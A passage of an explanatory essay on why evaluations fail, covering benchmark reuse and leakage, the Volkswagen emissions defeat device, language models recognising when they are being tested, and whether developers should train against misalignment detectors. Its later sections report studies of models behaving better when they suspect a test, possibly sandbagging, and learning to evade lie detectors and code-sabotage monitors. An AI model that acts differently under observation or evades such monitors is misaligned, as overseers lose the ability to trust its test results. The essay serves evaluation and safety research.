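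Dwork and colleagues did not intend anyone to use those constants directly. In their experiment they chose parameters below what the proof requires, and Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting on 10,000 examples. It also let the analyst build a good classifier when 20 of the attributes did predict the label. The accuracy it reports can be off by up to the threshold, which was four points here, so it is not precise enough for a developer comparing two models that differ by one point.

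### The Ladder

A public leaderboard only needs to show each team's best result, which is a narrower task than Thresholdout's. Blum and Hardt's Ladder therefore compares each new submission with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it republishes the old best score, and the team learns only that it has not improved enough.

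If each improvement must be at least one percentage point, a score can improve at most about a hundred times. A full record of what the leaderboard revealed needs to list only those improvements and when they happened. By Blum and Hardt's count, that takes at most 1,900 bits for a thousand submissions and 2,900 bits for a million. Kaggle published scores to five decimal places, which is about 17 bits per submission, or 17 million bits for a million submissions.

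Even 1,900 bits would allow a gap of 26 points on a test of 10,000 questions, so the worst-case guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Its main advantage is that the Ladder's error limit grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error of Kaggle's leaderboard under the voting attack grows with the square root of that number.

Because the right step is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically, by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain. They acknowledge that this test is a heuristic, because the usual assumptions of significance testing fail once competitors have seen earlier scores. They simulated the voting attack against this version with 4,000 publicly scored labels, and strengthened the attack by keeping only submissions that had improved the published score. The Ladder's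 score for the final vote was only slightly too good, while the score from Kaggle's method was far too good.

A team with several accounts can get around the limit, because each account has its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each submission with all the scores already on the leaderboard instead of with the team's own previous best. This works even if teams have more than one account.

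### ImageNet and Kaggle

The theory describes what a determined attacker or an unlucky analyst could do, which may be very different from what researchers did. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both collections of labelled images, were among the most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

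These drops are large enough to look like the result of years of reuse, and the information bound allows for that. CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images, so a 15-point gap from overfitting would require about 650 bits of information about the test set, which is not much for a field that published its scores for years. The argument against overfitting comes from the pattern across models.

Recht and colleagues found that each point of improvement on the original test went with more than a point of improvement on the new one, and that the order of the models was almost exactly the same. If researchers had raised their scores partly by adapting to the original test, newer models should have lost some of their lead on the new images. For example, an older model that scored 70% on the original test and a newer one that scored 80% might have scored 60% and 65% on the new one. Recht and colleagues'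 explanation for their results is that the new images were slightly harder, despite the effort to match them, and that even that small change lowered the models' accuracy.

The classifiers scored lower on the new test, but their ranking held. The old scores therefore showed which classifier was better, but not how often it would be wrong on new photographs. The drop is not clear evidence of gaming, because a harder test would also lower the scores of models that nobody had tuned to the old one.

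Kaggle's private scores allow a more direct comparison, because the company normally splits one set of examples at random, so any difference in difficulty between the public and private parts should be due to chance. Blum and Hardt examined a contest to predict the quality of photographs, with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle used 3,600 examples for the public scores and 8,400 for the private ones. The top 50 submissions did slightly worse on the public examples, whereas overfitting would make them do better there, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

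Blum and Hardt describe this contest as having little overfitting, but one contest is weak evidence. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private results across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why real competitors overfit the test set so little. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats her previous best is in effect running the Ladder by hand. She ignores small differences, so she takes very little information from each score. Competitors also submit real classifiers, which tend to make the same mistakes, and this probably helps. In the photograph contest, the best submissions failed on roughly the same examples, so luck had little effect on which of them had the best public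 score.

These results are evidence against strictly requiring that a judgment not be fed back. Researchers chose models by their ImageNet scores for years, and the scores still ranked the models correctly. Feedback seems to do little harm when it's coarse and building a better classifier is the easiest way to raise the score. It would be risky to assume the same of a system that searches for high scores automatically, since it can make as many queries as the voting attack requires.

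A ranking can also contain little information for reasons unrelated to reuse. In the photograph contest, Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the leader of the public ranking with each of the next nine submissions. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader, so the order of the others could have been due to chance.

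### When the questions themselves leak

Leakage is more damaging than reuse because it gives a model the questions and answers instead of a summary score. Keeping the test apart from the training data used to be enough to prevent it. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) argues that this separation is hard to guarantee for models trained on the whole internet. A developer may remove a benchmark from the training data but still include the web pages that its questions came from. Secret questions can also reach a developer when outsiders send them to a model through its public interface. Developers also train small models on text written by larger ones, which can pass on the contamination.

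One way to look for leakage is to test models on new questions that resemble the old ones. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 primary-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, was widely used to compare language models. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while many of the strongest models did about as well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that they had memorised parts of it.

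The unevenness of the drops matters more than their average size, because a model that had seen many of the questions could rank above a better one that had seen few. Talwar notes that scores on GSM8K and GSM1k still correlate, so the old benchmark is still somewhat useful for comparing models, but he doubts that this is enough to estimate accurately how often a model will be right.

An easier check is to shuffle the options in multiple-choice questions. Talwar cites work by Zong and colleagues, who found that this significantly lowered models' scores on several benchmarks. A model that has memorised "the answer is C" will fail when the right answer moves to A. A model that favours certain positions will also fail, even if it has never seen the question, so a drop in score alone doesn't prove exposure.

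Mistakes in a benchmark can be confused with leakage, although they usually lower scores, whereas leakage raises them. Programming benchmarks typically grade a model's code by running automatic tests on it, and some of those tests reject correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the instructions never mention. Suppose 20 out of 100 problems have this fault. A model that hasn't seen the official solutions and solves 90% of the other 80 problems scores 72. A weaker model that solves only 70% of them gets 56, but if its training data included the official solutions, it may reproduce the expected code on 18 of the faulty problems and score 74.

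The weaker model ranks higher because of both faults together. A pass on a sound problem is evidence of skill, although exposure to the solution weakens that evidence. When a faulty problem requires a name that the instructions don't give, a pass is mostly evidence of exposure. Repairing the tests would give the stronger model credit for its correct solutions, but it would not remove the weaker model's advantage from exposure to the answers. An auditor therefore needs to count faulty tests and leaked solutions separately, and can't treat a benchmark's low scores as evidence that it hasn't leaked.

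### Evaluation without fresh questions

Talwar asks what an evaluator can still find out about a model that may have seen her questions when she cannot write new ones. In his setting, she has a random sample of cases with correct answers and sees the model's outputs on them. The developer may have trained on the same sample, and she knows nothing about how the model works.

Talwar proves that an evaluator can estimate a model's accuracy only if a small number of cases make up nearly all of the model's real use. Suppose one model is right about everything, and another is right about every case in the sample and wrong about everything else. The evaluator sees identical outputs, so she must give both models the same estimate. If the sampled cases make up 60% of real use, the first model is right 100% of the time and the second 60%. Her safest estimate is 80%, which is off by 20 points for both.

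More sampling helps only if it covers more of what users will ask. If cases rarely repeat, as with essays or photographs, any sample misses almost all of real use. Other measures have the same problem, because Talwar's proof covers any score that differs between a good answer and a bad one.

When use is concentrated in relatively few cases, the evaluator can split her sample in two. She records the model's answers to the cases in one half and uses the other half to estimate how common each case is. Any case in the second half that did not appear in the first counts as wrong, which makes the estimate cautious. She can also measure how concentrated the cases are from the sample, rather than assume it. If they are too varied, she gets a wide range rather than false assurance.

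Talwar's example is a chatbot for a transport company. Many passengers will ask what a monthly pass costs, and the company needs to know whether the chatbot answers correctly, even if the question appeared in its training data a thousand times. Leaving the question out to avoid contamination would make the test worse. Word use is also concentrated, with 1,000 words making up nearly three-quarters of the text in a large collection of Reddit posts, and 10,000 making up nearly 93%.

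Talwar also mentions a finding that over 30% of real prompts to ChatGPT fall into one of 66 kinds of task. This is less reassuring, because two prompts of the same kind can have different answers. A model that has memorised one letter of complaint may still write a bad one about something else. The theorem would apply only if success on one example of a task reliably meant success on the others, and contamination makes that doubtful.

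Samples the model may have seen are also much less efficient than fresh ones. Suppose 1,000 cases cover all of real use and each has one correct answer. To get within 15 points of the true accuracy with 90% confidence, Talwar's formula requires about 2.6 million samples that the model may have seen, while about 70 fresh ones would be enough. A more careful proof might reduce the 2.6 million, but he shows that in the worst case the number must grow with the number of common cases. A model that has seen the sample could make its mistakes on cases that are more common in real use than in the sample.

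The evaluator can do better if she can give the model additional inputs, even without knowing the right answers, provided those answers follow a rule of a known type. Suppose the input is a row of switches, and the correct answer is whether an odd number of certain switches are on, but she does not know which ones. To check the model's answer for one setting, she flips a random group of switches and asks about the new setting, then asks about a setting in which only that group is on. Under any rule of this type, any two of the three answers determine what the third should be.

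She can repeat this with different random groups to recover the rule that the model mostly follows. She then compares that rule with the correct answers she has, and counts how often the model breaks it. Computer scientists call the procedure self-correction. She still needs enough correct answers to identify the true rule, because a model could match all the answers she has while consistently following a different rule elsewhere.

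This helps with some mathematical tasks, but there is no such rule for honesty or good writing. Evaluating those requires fresh cases and someone who can judge the answers. Held-out human judgment can meet the second need.

### Training for a known kind of task

Fresh questions solve the problem of leaked answers, but not the problem of heavy training on a benchmark's subject. A developer who knows that a benchmark consists of school mathematics can train heavily on school mathematics. The model's gains will carry over to new questions of the same kind, so a test like GSM1k won't reveal the problem, just as the parallel form in the 1991 school study didn't reveal most of the inflation. Whether this is gaming depends on the target property. The gain is real if the score is meant to show skill at school mathematics, but the score will mislead people who read it as a sign of general ability.

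In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model AI evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants AI systems to do well on everything society needs, but has tests for only some of it. The developer, who may know of other important tasks, trains whatever system will get the best expected score. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set can guarantee the best result for society if it omits some important tasks.

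They propose that the evaluator draw one task at random from a private collection after the developer has finished training. The developer therefore has to prepare for every task he thinks the collection might contain. If his beliefs about the collection match what society needs, he trains the ideal system, even though the actual collection is incomplete. This resembles Lazear's secret exam questions, except that here secrecy can make the developer prepare for topics the evaluator has never thought of.

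The result depends heavily on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues' upper bound on the loss to society is four times the distance between those beliefs and society's needs, multiplied by the maximum variation in a score on one task. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the weight that the developer puts on the wrong tasks. The loss can never exceed the maximum variation anyway, so the bound adds no information once a quarter of the weight is on the wrong tasks.

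Secrecy also becomes less effective with use. Scoring on more tasks reduces noise, but the developer learns more about the evaluator's collection from each task used. With 400 possible tasks and 32 used in each round, the guarantee no longer guarantees anything by the fifth round. With one task per round it lasts for more than 130 rounds, but the noise in the scores is almost six times as large. To use more tasks without losing the benefit of secrecy, the evaluator has to keep changing the collection. Truong and colleagues suggest adding tasks where users report failures that the existing tests did not predict.

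A simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, illustrates this. It reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the evaluator tests for only four. When she published her tasks, revealing more of them did not help with the other four skills. When she kept the test private, the outcome came close to the best possible if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks of his own to train on. In a longer, 200-round version, the harm from leakage grew steadily unless the evaluator corrected her collection, in which case it rose at first and then declined.

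None of this is evidence about how real developers behave. The simulation also assumes that a developer has a fixed amount of capacity, so improving one skill means losing some of another. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at law or programming, preparing for a known benchmark harms society less than the simulation suggests. The simulation also ignores a drawback of private tests, which is that outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. Evaluators may also struggle to change their tests quickly enough. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public suite of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

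## Diesel cars and language models that recognise a test

Writing new questions doesn't help when the test setting changes how the subject behaves. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented example, because engineers measured the same cars in the laboratory and on the road.

### Passing in the laboratory

To certify a new car in the United States, a technician drives it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published timetable of speeds called the FTP-75 cycle. The cycle takes 31 minutes, covers 17.8 km and averages 34 km/h. Regulators can compare cars fairly because every car follows the same timetable, but manufacturers know in advance exactly what driving the test involves.

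Regulators also checked cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but again on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) point out in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that no American rule required anyone to measure these cars' emissions on the road. These checks could detect a worn-out catalyst, but not a car that ran cleanly only in the laboratory.

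The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid for the study by Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University. European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx) on certain roads. The American project was small, with an award of about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

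### On the road in California

The researchers rented two of their three cars and got the third from a private owner, so no manufacturer had chosen or prepared them. None showed a fault code. Cars A and B had the same two-litre engine, but car A removed NOx with a trap that stores the gas and periodically breaks it down, while car B injected a urea solution into the exhaust. Car C had a three-litre engine and also used urea.

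Each car carried a portable gas analyser over four or five set routes, and two drivers took turns on repeat runs. California's regulator also tested cars A and B in its certification laboratory. The table shows average NOx emissions as multiples of the American limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 cycle | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
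| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 19 | 1.2 |

Thompson and colleagues summarise these results as 15 to 35 times the limit for car A and 5 to 20 times for car B. They also drove car B nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, and it averaged about six times the limit on that trip.

The Los Angeles city route is the closest comparison with the laboratory, because it roughly retraces the streets that engineers used to develop the FTP-75 cycle. Car A emitted about 45 times as much NOx per kilometre there as in the laboratory, and car B about 50 times as much. Traffic was slower than in the cycle, but the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions because catalysts work poorly when cold.

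Other explanations are too weak to account for the gap. When the researchers ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's own equipment, it read NOx about a fifth lower, so it probably didn't overstate emissions. The equipment and passengers made cars A and B about 10% heavier than in the laboratory. Car A emitted up to twice as much NOx on runs when it was burning soot out of its particle filter, which is far short of a factor of 45. Car C stayed fairly close to the limit everywhere except in the mountains, so a diesel car can drive in ordinary traffic without emitting twenty times the limit.

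An easier road test could have missed the problem, because car B's emissions fell below the limit on flat stretches of the Seattle trip, with cruise control set at about 120 km/h. A laboratory test with a different schedule of speeds might have missed it too. On the US06 cycle, which simulates fast and aggressive driving, car B emitted 97% less than the limit when it wasn't cleaning its filter.

### What the regulators found

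The 2014 report didn't name the cars or accuse anyone of cheating. Its possible explanations for car B's emissions included a catalyst that was too small and a urea system set to save fluid. The university later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

The road tests had shown a large gap but not its cause, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board demanded an explanation from Volkswagen. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

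On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation alleging that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that circumvented the emissions rules, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The software used inputs such as steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which closely matched the conditions of the federal test, according to the notice as quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* states that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test, and that in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. A week after the notice, the EPA added screening for such software to its testing.

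The university's road test met the three conditions for a held-out judgment. It was independent, because it measured the pollutant itself in a setting where the laboratory calibration could not make the result look better. Manufacturers had no reason to anticipate it, since no American rule required a road test. The results also didn't affect the cars' design before the measurements were complete. The variety of routes mattered too, because car B did well on flat highways.

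### Europe's road test

The European Union had started looking for a better test before the scandal. Thompson and colleagues describe two options that a working group thought promising: using randomly generated sequences of speeds in the laboratory, and measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. Random sequences would stop manufacturers from preparing for a single known one, but the car would still be on rollers, and the laboratory would still differ from a street in other ways.

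A wider set of measurements supported the road option. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 km, while the working group was preparing to add road tests to the approval of new models. From September 2017, new car models in the EU had to pass a road test.

When a road test is compulsory, manufacturers know to expect it, and the results have consequences for them. The test can still be informative if hills, weather and traffic vary enough that the easiest way to pass is to clean the exhaust in all conditions. If the rules allow only a narrow range of conditions, manufacturers can design for that range, and the road test starts to share the laboratory test's weakness.

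### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Developers often test a language model's honesty by putting it in an invented situation, such as one where it could finish a task by deceiving its user. Researchers can measure evaluation awareness, meaning the model's ability to recognise such a test, by asking the model directly, reading what it writes while working, or examining its internal states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal states of six models and found a distinction between test prompts and real ones in all of them.

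The direct method is the easiest to apply to commercial models. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and long coding sessions. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

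AUROC summarises the results. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

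AUROC is more informative here than the share of tests a model identifies, because a model that called everything a test would identify all of them. False alarms were common in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, where six models gave real coding conversations an average score of about 0.5 for being a test. In another of their experiments, three leading models gave several well-known benchmarks average scores above 0.83, but those scores alone don't show how well the models distinguish tests from real use.

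The wording of the question also matters a great deal. GPT-5.4 scored almost zero on two benchmarks when the question was about the user's motivation, but above 0.89 on the same transcripts when it was about where the transcripts came from. Treating either answer as the model's settled belief would be a mistake. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model, because questions chosen for one model can work badly on another. Using a fixed set lowered AUROC by as much as 0.08.

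Asking a model whether it is looking at a test suggests to it that it might be, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which they didn't test.

### Suspicion and changed behaviour

Models sometimes say unprompted that they may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that this kind of reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20% to 80%, over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their source is the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show which developer has the bigger problem.

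These rates also miss any recognition that a model doesn't put into words. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still notice them. Li and colleagues make the same caveat about reasoning models, citing Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A falling rate could therefore mean that tests have become more realistic, or only that the model mentions them less often.

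A model may write that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway, so a stated suspicion doesn't establish that its behaviour changed. Comparing runs where the model states a suspicion with runs where it doesn't gives only weak evidence, because the most artificial scenarios may differ in other ways, such as how tempting they make the bad option. A better experiment keeps the scenario fixed and changes only whether the model recognises it as a test.

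Researchers have come close to this by strengthening or weakening the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Li and colleagues list several studies in which this changed safety-related behaviour, including work in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's earlier tests of Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers weakened the signal. Weakening a signal can disturb other parts of a model's reasoning, so the rate in real use may not be 8%. The result is still much stronger evidence than a count of remarks about tests. OpenAI also accepts that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results.

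Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88 if its underlying scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 8% of real conversations. This underestimate is serious but much smaller than Volkswagen's, because the model also behaves well in real conversations that it mistakes for tests.

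A model that recognises a test might also behave worse in it, because it infers that nothing in the simulation has real consequences. In tests of ability, it might deliberately do badly, or exploit the fact that the task is a test to get a better score. So a developer who knows that a model recognises a test still doesn't know whether to adjust the result up or down.

### Where the analogy with cars fails

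Volkswagen created its second calibration to get cars through certification, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite work by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who found that OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about how a task would be judged purely as a result of training to improve its abilities. Reading context carefully helps with most tasks, and it may also let a model recognise that a scenario is artificial.

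This difference affects what a regulator can do. The EPA could demand an explanation from a company that had one, and the law already prohibited such software. A developer whose model behaves better in tests may not know why, and has no second calibration to remove. Training the model to stop mentioning tests could make matters worse, because it might still recognise them without saying so.

Even a well-meaning developer who keeps whichever version gets the best safety scores may favour one that behaves well mainly when it recognises a test. Li and colleagues measured the ability to recognise tests, not how a model came to act on it, so their results can't show whether this kind of selection has happened.

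### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can make a test more like real use by replaying past conversations, a method Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025. The developer takes a conversation with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Because the requests come from real users, they have the vagueness and clutter that invented scenarios tend to lack.

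Such a test can work without eliminating suspicion. In the earlier example, if the model suspected a test in 20% of replayed conversations, as it does in real use, the replays would show the correct 8% rate of misbehaviour, because suspicion would affect its behaviour equally in both.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, reports results close to this. Suspicion of a test appeared about as often in its simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. The method also predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, in 8 of 11 cases it was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate, and in 4 of 4 it was more accurate than tests with deliberately difficult prompts. These numbers are small, and a method no better than assuming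 the previous rate would still win 8 or more of 11 comparisons by luck about 11% of the time.

Replayed conversations still carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that every model they tried rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Replacing up to nine messages at the end of each conversation hardly reduced the effect.

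So a replay can look more or less like a test depending on which model's replies it contains, which may bias a comparison between developers. The result doesn't show that models can tell a replay from the original conversation. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible. They also warn that their examples of real use come from public sources and probably don't match any company's actual traffic.

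Replays are also poor at finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a developer who replays 100,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no example. She needs invented scenarios to look for such behaviour, and those are the tests that models recognise most easily. Past conversations also can't include requests that users will make only after they discover what the new model can do.

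## Misalignment detectors kept out of training

Suppose a developer tests a new model and catches it deceiving a user. She can penalise the deception in further training, or she can discard the model and train another one. Either way, she continues until a model passes. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that a pass means much less if she penalised the deception in training than if she discarded the models that failed.

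A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A misalignment detector is any test meant to tell such models from aligned ones. It might be a set of questions, a second model that reads the tested model's answers, or a program that examines the tested model's internal states.

### Discarding failures or penalising them

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on which safety measures developers should train on, summarises MacDermott's example, in which a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only one in ten works. Her detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

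Out of 100 models trained with ideas from the list, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too, so half of the 18 passing models are aligned. If the developer discards every failure and tries another idea, she will train about 5.6 models (1/0.18) on average until one passes, and that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Now suppose she adds a penalty for failing the detector to the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to lower the loss. MacDermott assumes that the detector is easy to get round, meaning that every misaligned model that fails it has almost the same weights as another misaligned model that passes. He expects gradient descent to find that other model. Nearly every model would then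 pass, but the share of aligned models would stay at about 10%.

The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule if each idea is a separate draw and the detector is as accurate as the developer thinks, because discarding failures amounts to drawing at random from the models that pass. The 10% figure is a conjecture about gradient descent, and MacDermott presents it as one. Gradient descent may not reach a nearby misaligned model that passes the detector, even if one exists. If the rest of the loss is 10 units higher for that model, a penalty of 1 unit for failing the detector won't push training there. There may also be an aligned model nearby.

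Penalising becomes the better method only if the conjecture is quite far wrong. The detector would have caught 81 of the 90 misaligned models. If the penalty repaired half of those and taught the rest to pass, about 50 models in 100 would be aligned. That matches the result of discarding, and takes one training run instead of 5.6. But the developer can't use the detector to tell how many models the penalty repaired, because all her models now pass.

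Discarding models that fail also selects models by their scores, so it too applies optimisation pressure. It does less damage because gradient descent never adjusts the weights in response to the detector, and each verdict gives the developer at most one bit, in the sense of the information bound for reused benchmarks. MacDermott compares it with looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Someone who stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but someone who puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize will pay the first person who looks up the translation.

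Real developers fall somewhere between the two. They usually look at what scored well and try variations on it, rather than picking their next idea at random. MacDermott accepts that this can overfit the detector, but thinks it is much closer to discarding than to gradient descent.

### Adding a second detector

A 50% chance of alignment gives a developer little reassurance about releasing a powerful model. A second detector can raise that chance, but how much depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes. In the table below, each detector is right 90% of the time, and the developer discards any model that either detector flags.

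| Detectors | Aligned among models that pass | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 |
| One | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two, with identical errors | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first one's errors | 65% | 7.7 |
| Two, with independent errors | 90% | 11.1 |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, each pass multiplies the odds of alignment by 9, so passing both raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1. The second result adds no information if the detectors make identical errors.

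The developer might prefer to train against one detector and hold the other back. Suppose the penalty corrects a quarter of the models that the first detector would have caught, and the rest learn to pass it. About 30% of her models are then aligned. If the second detector is still right 90% of the time, 80% of the models that pass it will be aligned, and she will need about three runs on average to get a model that passes. She may prefer this to holding both detectors back, which gives 90% after eleven runs. But if training against the first detector also makes the second less accurate, so that half of all misaligned models now pass it, the 80% falls to 44%.

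A detector can also be partly held out. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, and a developer can train against one fixed probe, then fit a new one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who expects the new probe to work. He is more worried about refitting the probe every hundred training steps, because this could teach the model to have internal states that no probe can read easily.

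### Measures worth training on

One reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic but denies that it favours holding detectors back in general. The odds of alignment after a pass depend on the odds before the test as well as on the likelihood ratio. Training on a detector tends to reduce the ratio, but it may also improve the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, a penalty that made the detector useless would reduce the ratio from 9 to 1. If the penalty also raised the odds before the test more than ninefold, the developer would still end up with a model more likely to be aligned. This might happen if she trained on the test early, while the model was too weak to fake a pass, and the values it learned at that stage survived later training. By the end of training, a misaligned model might be able to fake a pass whether or not she had trained on the test.

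Experiments suggest that the effect of training against a detector depends heavily on the detector's quality. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how the research organisation FAR used a lie detector in training language models. Under one common training method, the models learned to evade a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies, and they lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, they lied less than 25% of the time. A strong penalty for drifting away from the honest starting model also kept lying below 25%.

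The same essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to slip faults into code. When training used either of two monitors alone, the model learned to get past it, but its reasoning gave it no such advantage when training used both. The model dates from early 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

These results are a fair objection to any rule that developers should never train on a detector, but developers still need to hold one out. If a lie detector rarely fires, the model may be honest or may have learned to evade the detector, and FAR could tell which only by counting lies another way. Bronson Schoen makes the same point in reply to Nanda's argument that all alignment training optimises some imperfect measure. Schoen agrees, but thinks the important thing is to keep a detector that training hasn't compromised. He also expects companies to adopt any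 technique that seems to work unless somebody has already shown that it hides the problem.

### When all the ideas fail together

The 50% figure is calculated as if each training idea succeeds or fails independently of the others, but the ideas may all come from the same few people and rest on the same mistake. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does.

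If the first model passes the detector, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, because the failure is evidence that alignment is hard. After two failures, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get one eventually. Averaged over all cases, that model will be aligned 10% of the time, no more often than without the detector.

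MacDermott replies that his argument is meant for situations where some ideas work and others don't, and that even if alignment is easy, he doubts that everything will work. That seems reasonable, but the developer still doesn't know which situation she is in. She can protect herself by counting failures and deciding in advance how many she will accept before she gives up on the list. She should also be much less reassured by a pass on the tenth attempt than by one on the first.

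Critics suggest running the detector on cheap trial models and dropping the methods that do badly. This avoids wasting expensive runs on methods that never work. But it also uses the detector's results to choose the method, so the developer needs a different detector to judge the final model.

### A sound set-up instead of a good test

Others think that how developers train a model matters more than how they test it afterwards. If each training run cost $10 billion, discarding an average of 4.6 failures would waste $46 billion, and few companies would do it. A company that can afford only one run should care most about the chance that its first model is aligned. If it knows how to guarantee a good property through how it trains the model, it should, even if the test for that property then becomes useless because every model passes.

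John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, goes further and objects to training on any such measure, including people's ratings of a model's answers, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He wants researchers to understand the internal concepts of neural networks well enough to write the desired aim into a model directly. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* responds that this looks intractable, and that a model which keeps learning after release might overwrite that aim.

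A sound training set-up would be more useful than a good detector. If 90% of training runs produced an aligned model, a company that skipped testing would do better than MacDermott's developer does with her detector. But the company would need some reason to believe the 90% figure, and a measure it had already used to design the set-up would be weak evidence. The detector would also still be useful, since a pass would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 90% to nearly 99%.

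MacDermott accepts that his method achieves little if aligned models are very rare and detectors are poor. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Training against one detector and watching the others

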